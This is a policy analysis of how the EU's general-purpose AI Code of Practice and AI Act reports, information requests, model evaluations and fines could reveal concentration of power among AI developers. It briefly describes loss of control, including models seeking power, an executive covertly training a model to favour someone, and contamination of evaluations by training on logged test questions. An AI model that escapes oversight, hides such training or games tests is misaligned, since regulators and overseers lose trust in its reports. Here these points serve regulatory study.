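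Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code requires signatories to forecast when they will have a model beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. These forecasts are unusually valuable for detecting concentration because they concern models that don't exist yet. However, providers may draw on estimates they have made jointly with other providers. Forecasts that start from a shared estimate will tend to look alike, even when one company is pulling ahead.

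Measure 1.1(2)(d) requires the Framework to describe whether, and by what process, input from external actors, including governments, affects decisions to develop, release or use a model. Measure 7.2(3) requires the Model Report to state whether such input informed the decision on that particular model. If a government persuaded a developer to hold back a model until the government's intelligence agency had tried it, both documents should reflect this. A government's shareholding or contracts fall outside these measures unless they affect such a decision. The Code doesn't define "external actors", so a large investor or cloud supplier might count as one.

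Commitment 8 requires signatories to allocate responsibility for four tasks within the company: overseeing how it manages risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, examines how to interpret this commitment. It focuses on the allocation of the four tasks, which it describes as the part most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist.

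Better descriptions of these roles would help officials find out who can stop a release, but not who can dismiss that person. A founder with most of the votes might be able to replace the entire risk committee, and the Framework could still describe the committee's duties accurately.

### What a Model Report reveals

The Model Report must describe how the provider uses the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models (Measure 7.1(2)). This information helps in judging whether a company's lead will last. If its best model writes much of the code and runs many of the experiments for the next one, a small lead can grow, because competitors have weaker models for the same work. A careful provider would state which tasks the model performs and how much time it saves, but the Code requires only a description.

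Signatories must also report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's risks and explain how they ran and scored each test. They must include at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. These examples let officials see whether a score reflects real ability or a badly designed test.

Under Measure 7.3(4), the provider outlines the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how its more advanced models may differ from its current ones. "Assets" might include a new data centre, but the outline need only be "high-level".

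Measure 7.5 may be the most useful measure for detecting a hidden lead. Under it, signatories report changes that affect the wider risk landscape. The Code's examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models and designs that use computing power much more efficiently. (A scaling law is a regular relationship between an input to training, such as data, and a model's performance.) Officials would learn from these reports when a company's compute has fallen because its methods have improved rather than because its position has weakened.

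Another example is a technique that makes distributed training across several sites more practical. This could reduce concentration by helping developers that have no single enormous data centre, so Measure 7.5 can reveal either a rise or a fall in concentration.

Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months (Measure 7.6). The duty covers each company's own best models, so it applies to followers as well as leaders. A signatory need not update a report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is considered at least as safe as a suitable reference model for every risk.

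### How the documents bear on the four questions

| Item | Where it appears | Question it helps to answer | How the Office gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the next risk tier | Framework, 1.1(2)(c) | Who is ahead, and by how much | Unprompted |
| Influence of governments and other outsiders | Framework, 1.1(2)(d); Model Report, 7.2(3) | Which governments direct models; who directs developers | Unprompted |
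| Internal responsibility for risk | Framework, Commitment 8 | Who directs developers | Unprompted |
| Use in developing other models | Model Report, 7.1(2) | Who is ahead | Unprompted |
| Versions on the market or in use | Model Report, 7.1(3) | Who gets access | Unprompted |
| Evaluation results | Model Report, 7.3(1) | Who is ahead | Unprompted |
| Plans for the next six months | Model Report, 7.3(4) | Who is ahead | Unprompted |
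| New scaling laws and efficiency gains | Model Report, 7.5 | Who is ahead | Unprompted |
| Six-monthly updates | Model Report, 7.6 | Whether the lead is growing | Unprompted |
| Chip-days | Documentation form | Who has computing power | On request |
| Earlier models and sources of synthetic data | Documentation form | Which developers depend on others | On request |
| Distribution channels and licence | Documentation form | Who gets access, and on what terms | On request |

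The documents cover capability in much more detail than ownership. Neither the form nor the measures on Frameworks and Model Reports require a provider to disclose its shareholders, who controls their votes, its cloud and chip contracts, its total computing power, its revenue or the names of any exclusive customers.

The form records the provider's legal name, but two providers with the same majority shareholder would enter different names. Similarly, a provider that sold a model to only one bank could truthfully describe the distribution channel as enterprise access through an online interface.

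Under the Code, an outside evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. This rule evidently reflects a concern that such ties can compromise an evaluator's judgement, but the Code does not require providers to disclose similar ties of their own.

A provider could report a takeover or an exclusive contract under Measure 7.5, on the ground that it changes the risk landscape. But the measure's examples are all technical, so a provider could easily defend leaving it out. Some Model Reports may also discuss user numbers, because the Code lists the number of business users and end-users among the possible sources of systemic risk, but no measure requires the actual figures.

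### Who has signed, and what the others owe

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, September 2026 version) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. The others are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Open Hippo, Dweve and AI Studio Delta. The list covers most of the best-known Western developers and several small companies that may never train a systemic-risk model.

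xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore submit Frameworks and Model Reports to the Office like any other signatory, but has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Soon after the Code appeared, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Meta had refused to sign it. Meta is still not on the list of signatories, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Meta has signed the EU's separate code for AI-generated content, which is unrelated to Model Reports.

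Companies that haven't signed the Code are still bound by the Act. If they provide a systemic-risk model, they must notify the Commission, keep the Article 53 documentation and meet the extra duties on risk, incidents and security, but they can choose how to show that they comply. The Act doesn't require the Code's forecasts, six-month plans or notes on new scaling laws, so the Office may have none of these from Meta, which hasn't signed. If the second-best developer in some field were a non-signatory, officials comparing forecasts would compare the leader with the third-best developer and overestimate its lead.

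Signatories may also withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that withdrew just as it was pulling ahead would interrupt its series of reports when they mattered most. The main reason to stay is the lighter administrative burden. CSET calls the benefit a "presumption of conformity", though the Code's statement of objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

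### What the public can see

The public sees far less than the Office does. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Signatories may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. CSET criticised these limits because they reduce outside scrutiny.

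OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, released on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), is one such summary and also serves as the public safety framework that California's frontier AI law requires. It explains how OpenAI defines its risk tiers and which tests it uses, but its table of contents has no heading for forecasts of when models will reach the next tier. METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which the evaluation organization based largely on the Code, has a section on "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". The Office should find OpenAI's forecasts in the full Framework.

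Companies also publish material that the Code doesn't require. OpenAI reports test results in system cards issued with its major releases, and Anthropic maintains a voluntary safety policy alongside the framework it uses to comply with regulations. A researcher can compare published scores without the Office's help. Six-month plans and undisclosed efficiency gains reveal more about where the field is heading, but they are much harder to find in public.

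### Would the reports show a widening lead?

In favourable conditions, providers' reports could reveal that capability is becoming concentrated. For example, in January 2027 provider A might expect its models to reach a certain level of cyber capability in October, while provider B expects to get there in December. If in July A moves its forecast up to August and B postpones its own to February 2028, the expected gap grows from two months to six before either model exists. Officials might then find that A has reported a much more efficient design under Measure 7.5, and that its current model now runs most of its experiments. No single item would prove much, but together they would be strong evidence that A is increasing its lead over B.

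If ten providers each updated one Model Report every six months, the Office would receive 20 updates a year, few enough for a small team to compare closely.

The comparison would be much harder in practice because each provider defines its own tiers. B might forecast a later date only because its tier is more demanding. Providers also differ in how cautiously they apply their tiers. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A rival that waited for proof would place an equally capable model one tier lower, so OpenAI would appear to be ahead.

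The drafters left these differences in place. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, the standard measures that would have made reports easier to compare, and told readers not to expect any in the final version. The final text also cut detail on what Frameworks should contain, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Company policies varied that autumn. A table by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists a differently titled document for each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

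Providers also write their own reports. A company that has to justify releasing a model has an incentive to understate its dangerous capabilities, and even an honest company can underestimate its model by testing it badly. Signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

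The Code partly remedies this by generally requiring signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of each model they have on the market. An evaluator that ran the same tests on several companies' models would produce better evidence of a lead than any of those companies could. Model Reports must also include any available reports from outside evaluators that took part in the provider's own assessments, subject to confidentiality.

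Providers' results are also hard to compare because each model is reported separately, at different times. Suppose two providers have equal scores on the same test and both improve by four points a month. If one reports in March and the other in August, the second will seem to lead by 20 points. The Office could avoid this by asking all providers for results on the same date, but the Code does not set one.

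Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, reported that signatories including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined a group led by the Office to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. The Office could raise a shared set of tests and reporting dates there, since these would fit the group's agenda. Officials also appear to have begun looking across the whole field. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum. It is not publicly known whether the review drew on Model Reports.

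## How the Code of Practice treats concentration of power as a risk

The Code of Practice mentions concentration of power but largely leaves each signatory to decide whether it is a systemic risk of its model. A Model Report covers only the systemic risks that the signatory has identified. If a signatory leaves out concentration of power, the AI Office will receive no assessment of it, however dominant the company becomes.

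### Two lists of risks

Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's Code, in the final text of July 2025, sets out four "specified systemic risks". Every signatory must assess them for each systemic-risk model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
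- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Concentration of power appears only in Appendix 1.1, which covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples, which signatories "will draw upon" when they list possible risks, include major accidents and threats to democratic processes or economic security. "Risks from concentration of power" comes near the end of the examples, in the same clause as hateful and illegal content.

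The Code doesn't define "concentration of power". The phrase could mean a company that dominates a market, a government that directs a frontier laboratory, or a few executives who use a model to take over public institutions. A provider could therefore choose whichever meaning is easiest to dismiss.

### Where the risk can drop out

To identify risks outside the four, a signatory first lists those that "could stem from the model and be systemic". It then checks whether each risk has the three essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2.1, which come from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

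Appendix 1.2.2 adds six contributing characteristics, and concentration of power fits most of them well. It grows with a model's capabilities and reach, is hard to reverse, and lets a few actors affect many people. But a provider can drop a risk that has all six if it finds that an essential characteristic is missing.

| Step | What the signatory does | How concentration of power can drop out |
|---|---|---|
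| Listing, Measure 2.1(1)(a) | Lists possible systemic risks from the model | The signatory attributes the danger to companies or governments rather than the model |
| Analysis, Measure 2.1(1)(b) | Examines the nature and sources of each risk | It finds that an essential characteristic is missing |
| Scenarios, Measure 2.2 | Describes how the risk could materialise | It keeps the risk but considers only mild scenarios |
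| Acceptance, Measure 4.1 | Judges the risk by criteria it has set itself | It finds the risk acceptable |
| Model Report, Measure 7.3 | Describes how it identified risks and what it found | It describes its method in general terms and doesn't explain why it rejected this risk |

A signatory can do any of this in good faith and still follow the Code, but it might not comply with the Act itself. If the Commission or a court decided that concentration of power meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, a provider that had dropped it could be in breach.

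The Office can make it harder for signatories to leave concentration of power off their lists of risks. When signatories compile these lists, they must take into account relevant information that the Office or the scientific panel has sent them or made public. If the Office published a short statement that concentration of power can be a systemic risk, with two or three scenarios, every signatory would have to consider it.

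A provider must define measurable tiers of capability for the four specified risks. If it keeps concentration of power on its list of risks, it may use other criteria for that risk when tiers are unsuitable. The forecasts in a Framework cover only risks with tiers, so a provider that uses other criteria could assess concentration of power without forecasting when it might become serious.

The Code's remedies also fit this risk badly. If a risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to withhold the model, restrict access to it or withdraw it, as necessary. Suppose a developer has the only model that can find a certain class of flaw in bank software. Keeping the model off the market makes attacks less likely but leaves the developer as the only company with that ability. Similarly, the Code's security measures limit how many employees can access an unreleased model's parameters,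 which makes the model harder to steal but concentrates access to it.

### The dispute over Article 3(65)

A provider that wants to exclude concentration of power as a systemic risk will probably rely on the requirement that such a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. This phrase has two possible readings.

A model gives its developer far more power when rivals are a year behind than when four rivals have equally capable models, even though the model itself is the same. The narrow reading therefore excludes concentration, because the danger comes from who holds the model and what everyone else has, so it is not specific to capabilities. On this reading, competition law is the right tool for it.

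The broad reading starts from the fact that a model anyone can download gives its holder little power over others. On this reading, the danger arises with the most advanced models, which are the ones the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities covers, and it spreads as businesses build on the leading model and become unable to switch. Supporters can add that other systemic risks also depend on circumstances. For example, the harm from cyberattacks depends on how well hospitals and banks defend themselves, yet the Code treats cyber offence as specific to capabilities. Appendix 1.3.3 also lists the number of users and the way a provider releases its model among the sources of systemic risk.

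Hacker and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "specific". They are concerned with discrimination, false output and environmental damage, but the distinctions matter just as much for concentration of power.

- **A category of risk that only the most advanced models pose.** Cyberattacks would fail this test, because older models can help with them too. Concentration would probably fail as well, since a company can gain power from an ordinary model on which everyone happens to depend.
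- **A level of risk that is significantly higher with the most advanced models.** Hacker and colleagues conclude that this meaning prevails. It fits the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with capabilities.
- **A risk from any capability that the most advanced models have, even if older models share it.** Almost any large-scale harm could then qualify. Hacker and colleagues would prefer such an open definition but find that it conflicts with the Commission's guidelines.

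Under the prevailing meaning, the answer depends on the provider's lead. Suppose a provider has a 0.1% chance per year of gaining control over an essential service if rivals match its model, and a 2% chance if rivals are a year behind. If the harm would be equally severe in both cases, the lead makes the risk 20 times greater. A provider therefore can't decide whether the risk belongs in its Model Report without estimating how far ahead it is, and the AI Office needs the same estimate to detect concentration.

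The narrow reading is convincing for only some forms of power. A company that raises its prices or refuses to supply a rival is exploiting scarcity, as the owner of the only port on an island could. But a model that can do the work of thousands of analysts and programmers lets a small group do things that once required the cooperation of many people, some of whom might have refused. The model's capability creates that power, so the words "specific to" should not exclude it.

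The other two essential characteristics create difficulties in different cases. Hacker and colleagues describe a narrow reading of "Union market" that counts only economic effects. They prefer a broader reading that includes fundamental rights, because EU law builds the market on them. Market concentration qualifies under either reading, since high prices and dependence on one supplier are economic effects. A government's use of a model to watch its critics might have no obvious effect on trade, so a provider would need the broader reading to include that risk.

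A risk counts as systemic only if it can spread across the value chain, and this requirement is harder to meet when access to a model is highly restricted. Risks from a model that thousands of businesses build on clearly meet it. If one government has sole use of a model, no other company builds on it, so the concentration of access may itself put the risk outside the definition.

CDT, a digital rights organisation, objects to tying each risk so closely to frontier capabilities. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), it argues that a further test for each risk is unnecessary because a model already has to qualify as a systemic-risk model. CDT wants providers to consider the scale of a model's impact as well, because recital 110 mentions reach alongside capabilities. CDT was defending fundamental rights, but its argument would also cover the power a company gains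 when a whole economy relies on its model.

### How the wording changed

Researchers treated concentration of power as a systemic risk before the drafters finished the Code of Practice. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 of the 1,781 documents they found in academic databases and sorted the risks described there into 13 categories. One category, "Power", covers the concentration of military, economic or political power in entities that possess or control AI.

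Uuk and colleagues wanted to help policymakers, who were then preparing the Code, but their paper only records what academics discussed, without judging how plausible each risk is. They used "systemic risk" broadly, for any large-scale threat to society, so the taxonomy doesn't show that concentration meets the Act's narrower test. They define the concentration category by who holds AI, which makes the risk hard to fit under that test.

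*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) has a shorter list. It divides the risks that the Act mentions into four groups, none of which is concentration of power: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety (including weapons), and harmful bias.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) didn't name concentration of power either. It listed six mandatory risks: the forerunners of today's four, large-scale discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research. Signatories could add others, and the draft suggested considering effects on economic stability, democratic processes and human agency. It also invited readers to suggest additions to the main list.

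Two features of this draft would have helped with concentration of power. It invited signatories to consider who was driving a risk, with states, groups and individuals among the options. The final Code has no such heading. The draft also listed automated AI research, which can widen a leader's advantage, separately. The final Code instead mentions it as a capability and as a possible route to loss of control, so a provider might ask only whether the automated research stays under human control, and not how it affects the company's lead.

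The drafters received 354 submissions on this version, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) mentioned concentration, but as a possible side effect of the Code. ALLAI feared that if the Code failed to match the Act's rules for high-risk AI, fewer companies would build on these models and the power to innovate would become more concentrated in their developers. CDT (2024) complained that the list of risks favoured theoretical safety concerns over existing harm to fundamental rights. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts many downloadable models, warned against handling such risks purely at the level of the model, without regard to context.

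The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, came closer. It asked signatories to consider single points of failure due to "system-wide reliance on a small number of models". It also explained that the drafters' criteria for choosing risks included whether major international reports recognised a risk and whether a provider could assess it.

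Concentration of power is well recognised as a risk. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), one of the reports the drafters named, warns in a section on market concentration and single points of failure that general-purpose AI could centralise decision-making in a few companies more than ever before. It is less clear whether a provider can assess this risk, because a company knows very little about its rivals' unreleased models. However, a signatory can study the models already on the market, and the final Code lists market analysis among the methods for gathering information about a risk.

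This draft required signatories to "treat" the five main risks as systemic but only to "consider" the others, including reliance on a few models. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* called the effect of this distinction unclear and argued that it left providers too much room for subjective judgement.

The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It now required providers to select which additional risks deserved further assessment, and it moved discrimination to the optional list. In a passage CDT quotes, the drafters explained that other laws, including the Digital Markets Act (the EU's law on dominant online platforms), dealt better with the optional risks. CDT replied that this Act covers only companies the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and that some model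 providers have not been designated.

5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (April 2025), a joint letter to the Commission, protested against making it voluntary to assess risks to rights and risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The final Code mentions both kinds of material in Appendix 1.1, in the same clause as concentration of power, but didn't add them to the list of risks that providers must assess.

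The phrase "concentration of power" entered the text after the second draft, and who proposed it is unconfirmed. The final Code also no longer refers to reliance on a small number of models. That was arguably a loss, because officials can count how many hospitals or banks rely on one model but have nothing definite to count for "concentration of power".

### What providers have published

It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral or xAI has assessed concentration of power in a published framework or report summary. METR's sample framework, based mainly on the Code's third draft, shows what a company might produce if it followed the text closely. Its risk headings are cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

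If a public document doesn't mention concentration of power, that would be weak evidence that the provider never considered it. Summaries of Model Reports need only describe the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level, and signatories don't have to list the risks they considered and rejected. The full Model Report is a better place to look, because it must describe how the provider identified risks of the types in Appendix 1.1.

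### Partial overlaps with the mandatory risks

Harmful manipulation covers one important route to power. If a model can change the views of voters or ministers through long, personalised conversations, its provider must assess that danger. The Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself, so a provider should consider its own lobbying and political messaging as well as its customers'. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatory group led by the AI Office has discussed this risk. But a company can also gain power without deceiving anybody, for instance by becoming the only supplier of something that governments need.

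Loss of control covers models that escape human direction, including models that seek power for themselves. This is nearly the opposite of concentration of power in human hands. A model that obeys a small group of executives would pass every test for loss of control and could still give those executives enormous power.

The rules on insider threats look more promising, because the Code's definition includes senior management. Signatories must guard against hostile operations by insiders through measures such as background checks, training and integrity tests for staff, and checks for tampering with training data. These checks could reveal, for example, that a manager had secretly trained a model to favour one person's interests.

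However, these rules protect the company's models from theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. A chief executive who openly orders staff to use a model against political opponents has authorised access, and the staff may not see the order as a hostile operation. The rules therefore work better against a rogue executive than against a company whose leaders agree.

### What a provider can say about its own power

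A provider has strong reasons not to report that it is becoming too powerful. Under Measure 4.2, it could not proceed with a model until it considered the risk acceptable, and the admission would be embarrassing if it reached competition officials or the press. The provider can also avoid writing scenarios, estimating probabilities and defending safeguards by dropping the risk at the start, which takes only a paragraph. Even well-meaning managers may believe that power is safe in their own hands.

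Outside evaluators are unlikely to correct this. CDT pointed out that the third draft required them to examine only the risks the provider had identified, not to look for ones it had missed. The final Code also links external evaluations to identified risks, so an evaluator hired to test for cyber offence has no reason to ask who controls the company.

Providers can more reasonably be expected to report facts they know, such as how many employees can use a version of the model without safeguards, whether one executive can change its instructions without a colleague's approval, and whether any customer has exclusive access. The Code already requires some of this, since a Model Report must include the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) and the principles the model should follow. Officials could check these for instructions to favour the company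 or its owners, but they would not see preferences the company instilled through training alone.

Officials can also learn from providers' reasons for dismissing the risk if they read several reports together. Suppose provider A dismisses concentration of power because B has an equally capable model, while B dismisses it because its own model is a year behind A's. At least one of them must be wrong. Officials couldn't determine which from the statements alone, because each provider has an interest in appearing less powerful than it is, but they would know which two models to test against each other.

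## Information requests, model evaluations and fines

Since August 2026, the Commission has not had to rely on voluntary cooperation when providers' reports are thin or contradict one another. It can demand documents and answers from a provider (Article 91 of the Act), test its models (Article 92), order it to reduce risks or withdraw a model (Article 93) and fine it (Article 101). Together these powers could fill many of the gaps in the reports, but there are limits on what the Commission can ask a company.

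### Requests for information

Under *Article 91* of the Act (European Commission online edition), the Commission can ask any provider of a general-purpose AI model for the documentation that the provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act. It doesn't have to suspect a breach, and the model doesn't have to pose systemic risk. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent, but doesn't have to.

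Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. These requirements give the provider its main grounds for objecting. It can argue that a question is unrelated to the stated purpose, or that the Commission could assess compliance without the answer. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

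The Commission may also ask a provider for information if the scientific panel makes a well-reasoned request. The information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks, which include warning of systemic risks and helping to develop ways to evaluate capabilities. A panel that wanted to design a common test for the leading models could plausibly ask for each provider's results on similar tests, even if nobody doubted that the providers complied. However, Article 91 cites Article 68(2) for the panel's tasks, while Article 92 cites the same paragraph for the criteria that experts must meet. A provider might try to exploit this drafting inconsistency.

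The Commission can use Article 91 to question only providers, not investors, chip suppliers or customers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are providers as well as large cloud companies, but the Commission could ask them only about their own compliance, not about the rivals that rent their data centres.

Information requests may partly make up for the reports that non-signatories of the Code of Practice don't send. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that under the Commission's guidelines, these companies can expect more requests, and more detailed ones, than signatories.

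### Could the Office ask about shareholders or cloud contracts?

If the Office asked every provider to name its large shareholders and enclose its cloud contracts, and said it wanted to study who controls frontier AI, the request would very probably fail. The Act doesn't forbid a provider to have one dominant owner or to rent everything from one cloud company, so the answers could not, on their own, show a breach. The Office would have to connect each question to a duty, which is much easier for some questions than for others.

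| Question to the provider | Duty that might justify it | Likely to meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enter the data centre or administer the servers that hold the model? | Protecting the model and its physical infrastructure (Article 55) | Yes |
| How many chip-hours did the cloud company bill for this training run? | Notifying the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP (Article 52) | Yes |
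| Which companies are your subsidiaries and associates? | Using evaluators who are independent of them (Code) | Probably, for signatories |
| Does any shareholder or customer have a say over releases? | Describing outside influence on decisions (Code) | Probably, for signatories |
| Who are your shareholders, and how many votes does each have? | Assessing concentration of power as a systemic risk (Article 55) | Only if the Act's definition of systemic risk covers it |
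| How much computing power have you reserved for the next three years, and at what price? | None that is obvious | No |

The Office could therefore request a cloud contract more easily than a list of shareholders, but it might not get the whole contract. The clauses on access and physical security clearly bear on compliance. The provider could reasonably redact the price, the length of the contract and any promise of exclusivity, which are the terms that matter most for concentration.

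Whether the Office can ask about a provider's shareholders depends on whether concentration of power counts as a systemic risk, which is disputed. If it does, the provider has to assess that risk, and officials could hardly judge the assessment without knowing who controls the company. Otherwise, the Office can ask only narrower questions, such as whether an owner can order a release over the risk committee's objections.

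It is also uncertain how strictly a court would read "necessary". In competition cases, the EU courts accept a request if the Commission could reasonably suppose that the information would help it establish an infringement, which gives officials considerable discretion. The Office can ask about owners informally, but a provider that declines to answer risks no fine.

### Evaluations

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can check whether a provider complies with the Act if the provider's answers to its information requests are insufficient (Article 92(1)(a)). It can also investigate systemic risks from a model classified as having them, "in particular" after a qualified alert (Article 92(1)(b)), which suggests that it can also start without an alert.

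Article 92(1)(b) lets the Office test a model to find out how dangerous it is, even if the provider has met every duty. For cyberattacks or biological weapons, this means measuring what the model can do. Officials also have a sound legal reason to compare models, since high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced ones. Article 92(1)(b) is therefore more useful than Article 91 for detecting concentration, but testing a model cannot reveal who holds the votes in the company.

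The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when. It can demand the source code, the model's weights (its parameters), access to the machines that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can have every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and possibly more.

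This deep access matters for measuring a lead in capability, because the public version of a strong model may refuse to write an attack program while a weaker model attempts it and scores higher. Officials with internal access could test both models without the safeguards and see which was more capable.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging where necessary to protect the evaluation. With logs, a provider could collect the test questions and train its next model on them, which would raise that model's score even if its general ability had not improved. If the questions stay secret, the Office can reuse them a year later to find out whether the gap between developers has grown.

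The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel. It selected the panel's members in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, or has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. This flexibility is useful because few people can test frontier models well, and many of them have worked with developers.

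A provider can object to an expert, with reasons. It can also go to the EU courts to challenge the decision demanding access, but a challenge does not normally suspend the decision. If the provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it.

### Measures and fines

Under Article 93, as Christoph explains, the Commission can require a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that businesses have under the EU's product surveillance rules, including the right to receive reasons for a decision and, unless the matter is urgent, to be heard before it is made.

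None of these measures is designed to reduce concentration, and a recall could increase it. If a market had four equal-sized developers and the Commission recalled one developer's only model, the HHI would rise from 2,500 to about 3,330, assuming that developer's customers spread evenly among the other three.

Binding commitments look more helpful. During a structured dialogue, a provider may offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. For example, a provider could commit to sending the results of an agreed set of cyber tests every three months. The Office would then receive comparable data without having to justify a new request each time.

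The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to comply with a request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, ignores a measure or refuses access to a model. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, sets the ceiling at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

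Maximum fine = the higher of 0.03 × T and €15 million

Three percent of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03), so the percentage applies above that level.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |
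| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that withhold information or refuse access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The figures probably come from Article 99, which uses them for misleading answers to national authorities. The difference matters because a provider hiding a serious breach might accept a 1% fine for withholding information if an honest answer could lead to a 3% fine.

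Turnover is a poor guide to capability. A laboratory with the world's best model but no sales yet would face a maximum fine of €15 million, even if investors had given it billions. The ceiling also lags behind growth. If a developer's turnover rises from €10 billion to €40 billion in a year, a fine imposed during that year can't exceed €300 million, or 0.75% of the year's sales. Article 101 doesn't specify whether a parent company's turnover counts. If it does, the Commission will have to establish who owns a provider before calculating the ceiling, but only when it is considering a fine.

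Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Commission finds an apparent infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can block a model from the market before opening proceedings.

A provider that ignores a request for information seems likely to receive a second one before being fined. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a new request if the first goes unanswered, and impose a fine if the provider doesn't answer that one either. This fits the title of the requests the Commission sent in August 2026, which Mätzler gives as "Simple request for information". Article 101 does not require a second request, but if the Commission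 routinely sends one, a provider can delay an unwelcome answer.

### Confidentiality, and what the Office may pass on

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose of the request.

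The duty to delete makes it harder to follow concentration over several years. If officials obtained a provider's cloud bills only to check one compute estimate, they would have to delete the bills after the check. They could keep the figures longer if they had a continuing supervisory purpose, such as tracking how systemic risk changes as models improve. The Office would therefore do well to define that purpose at the start.

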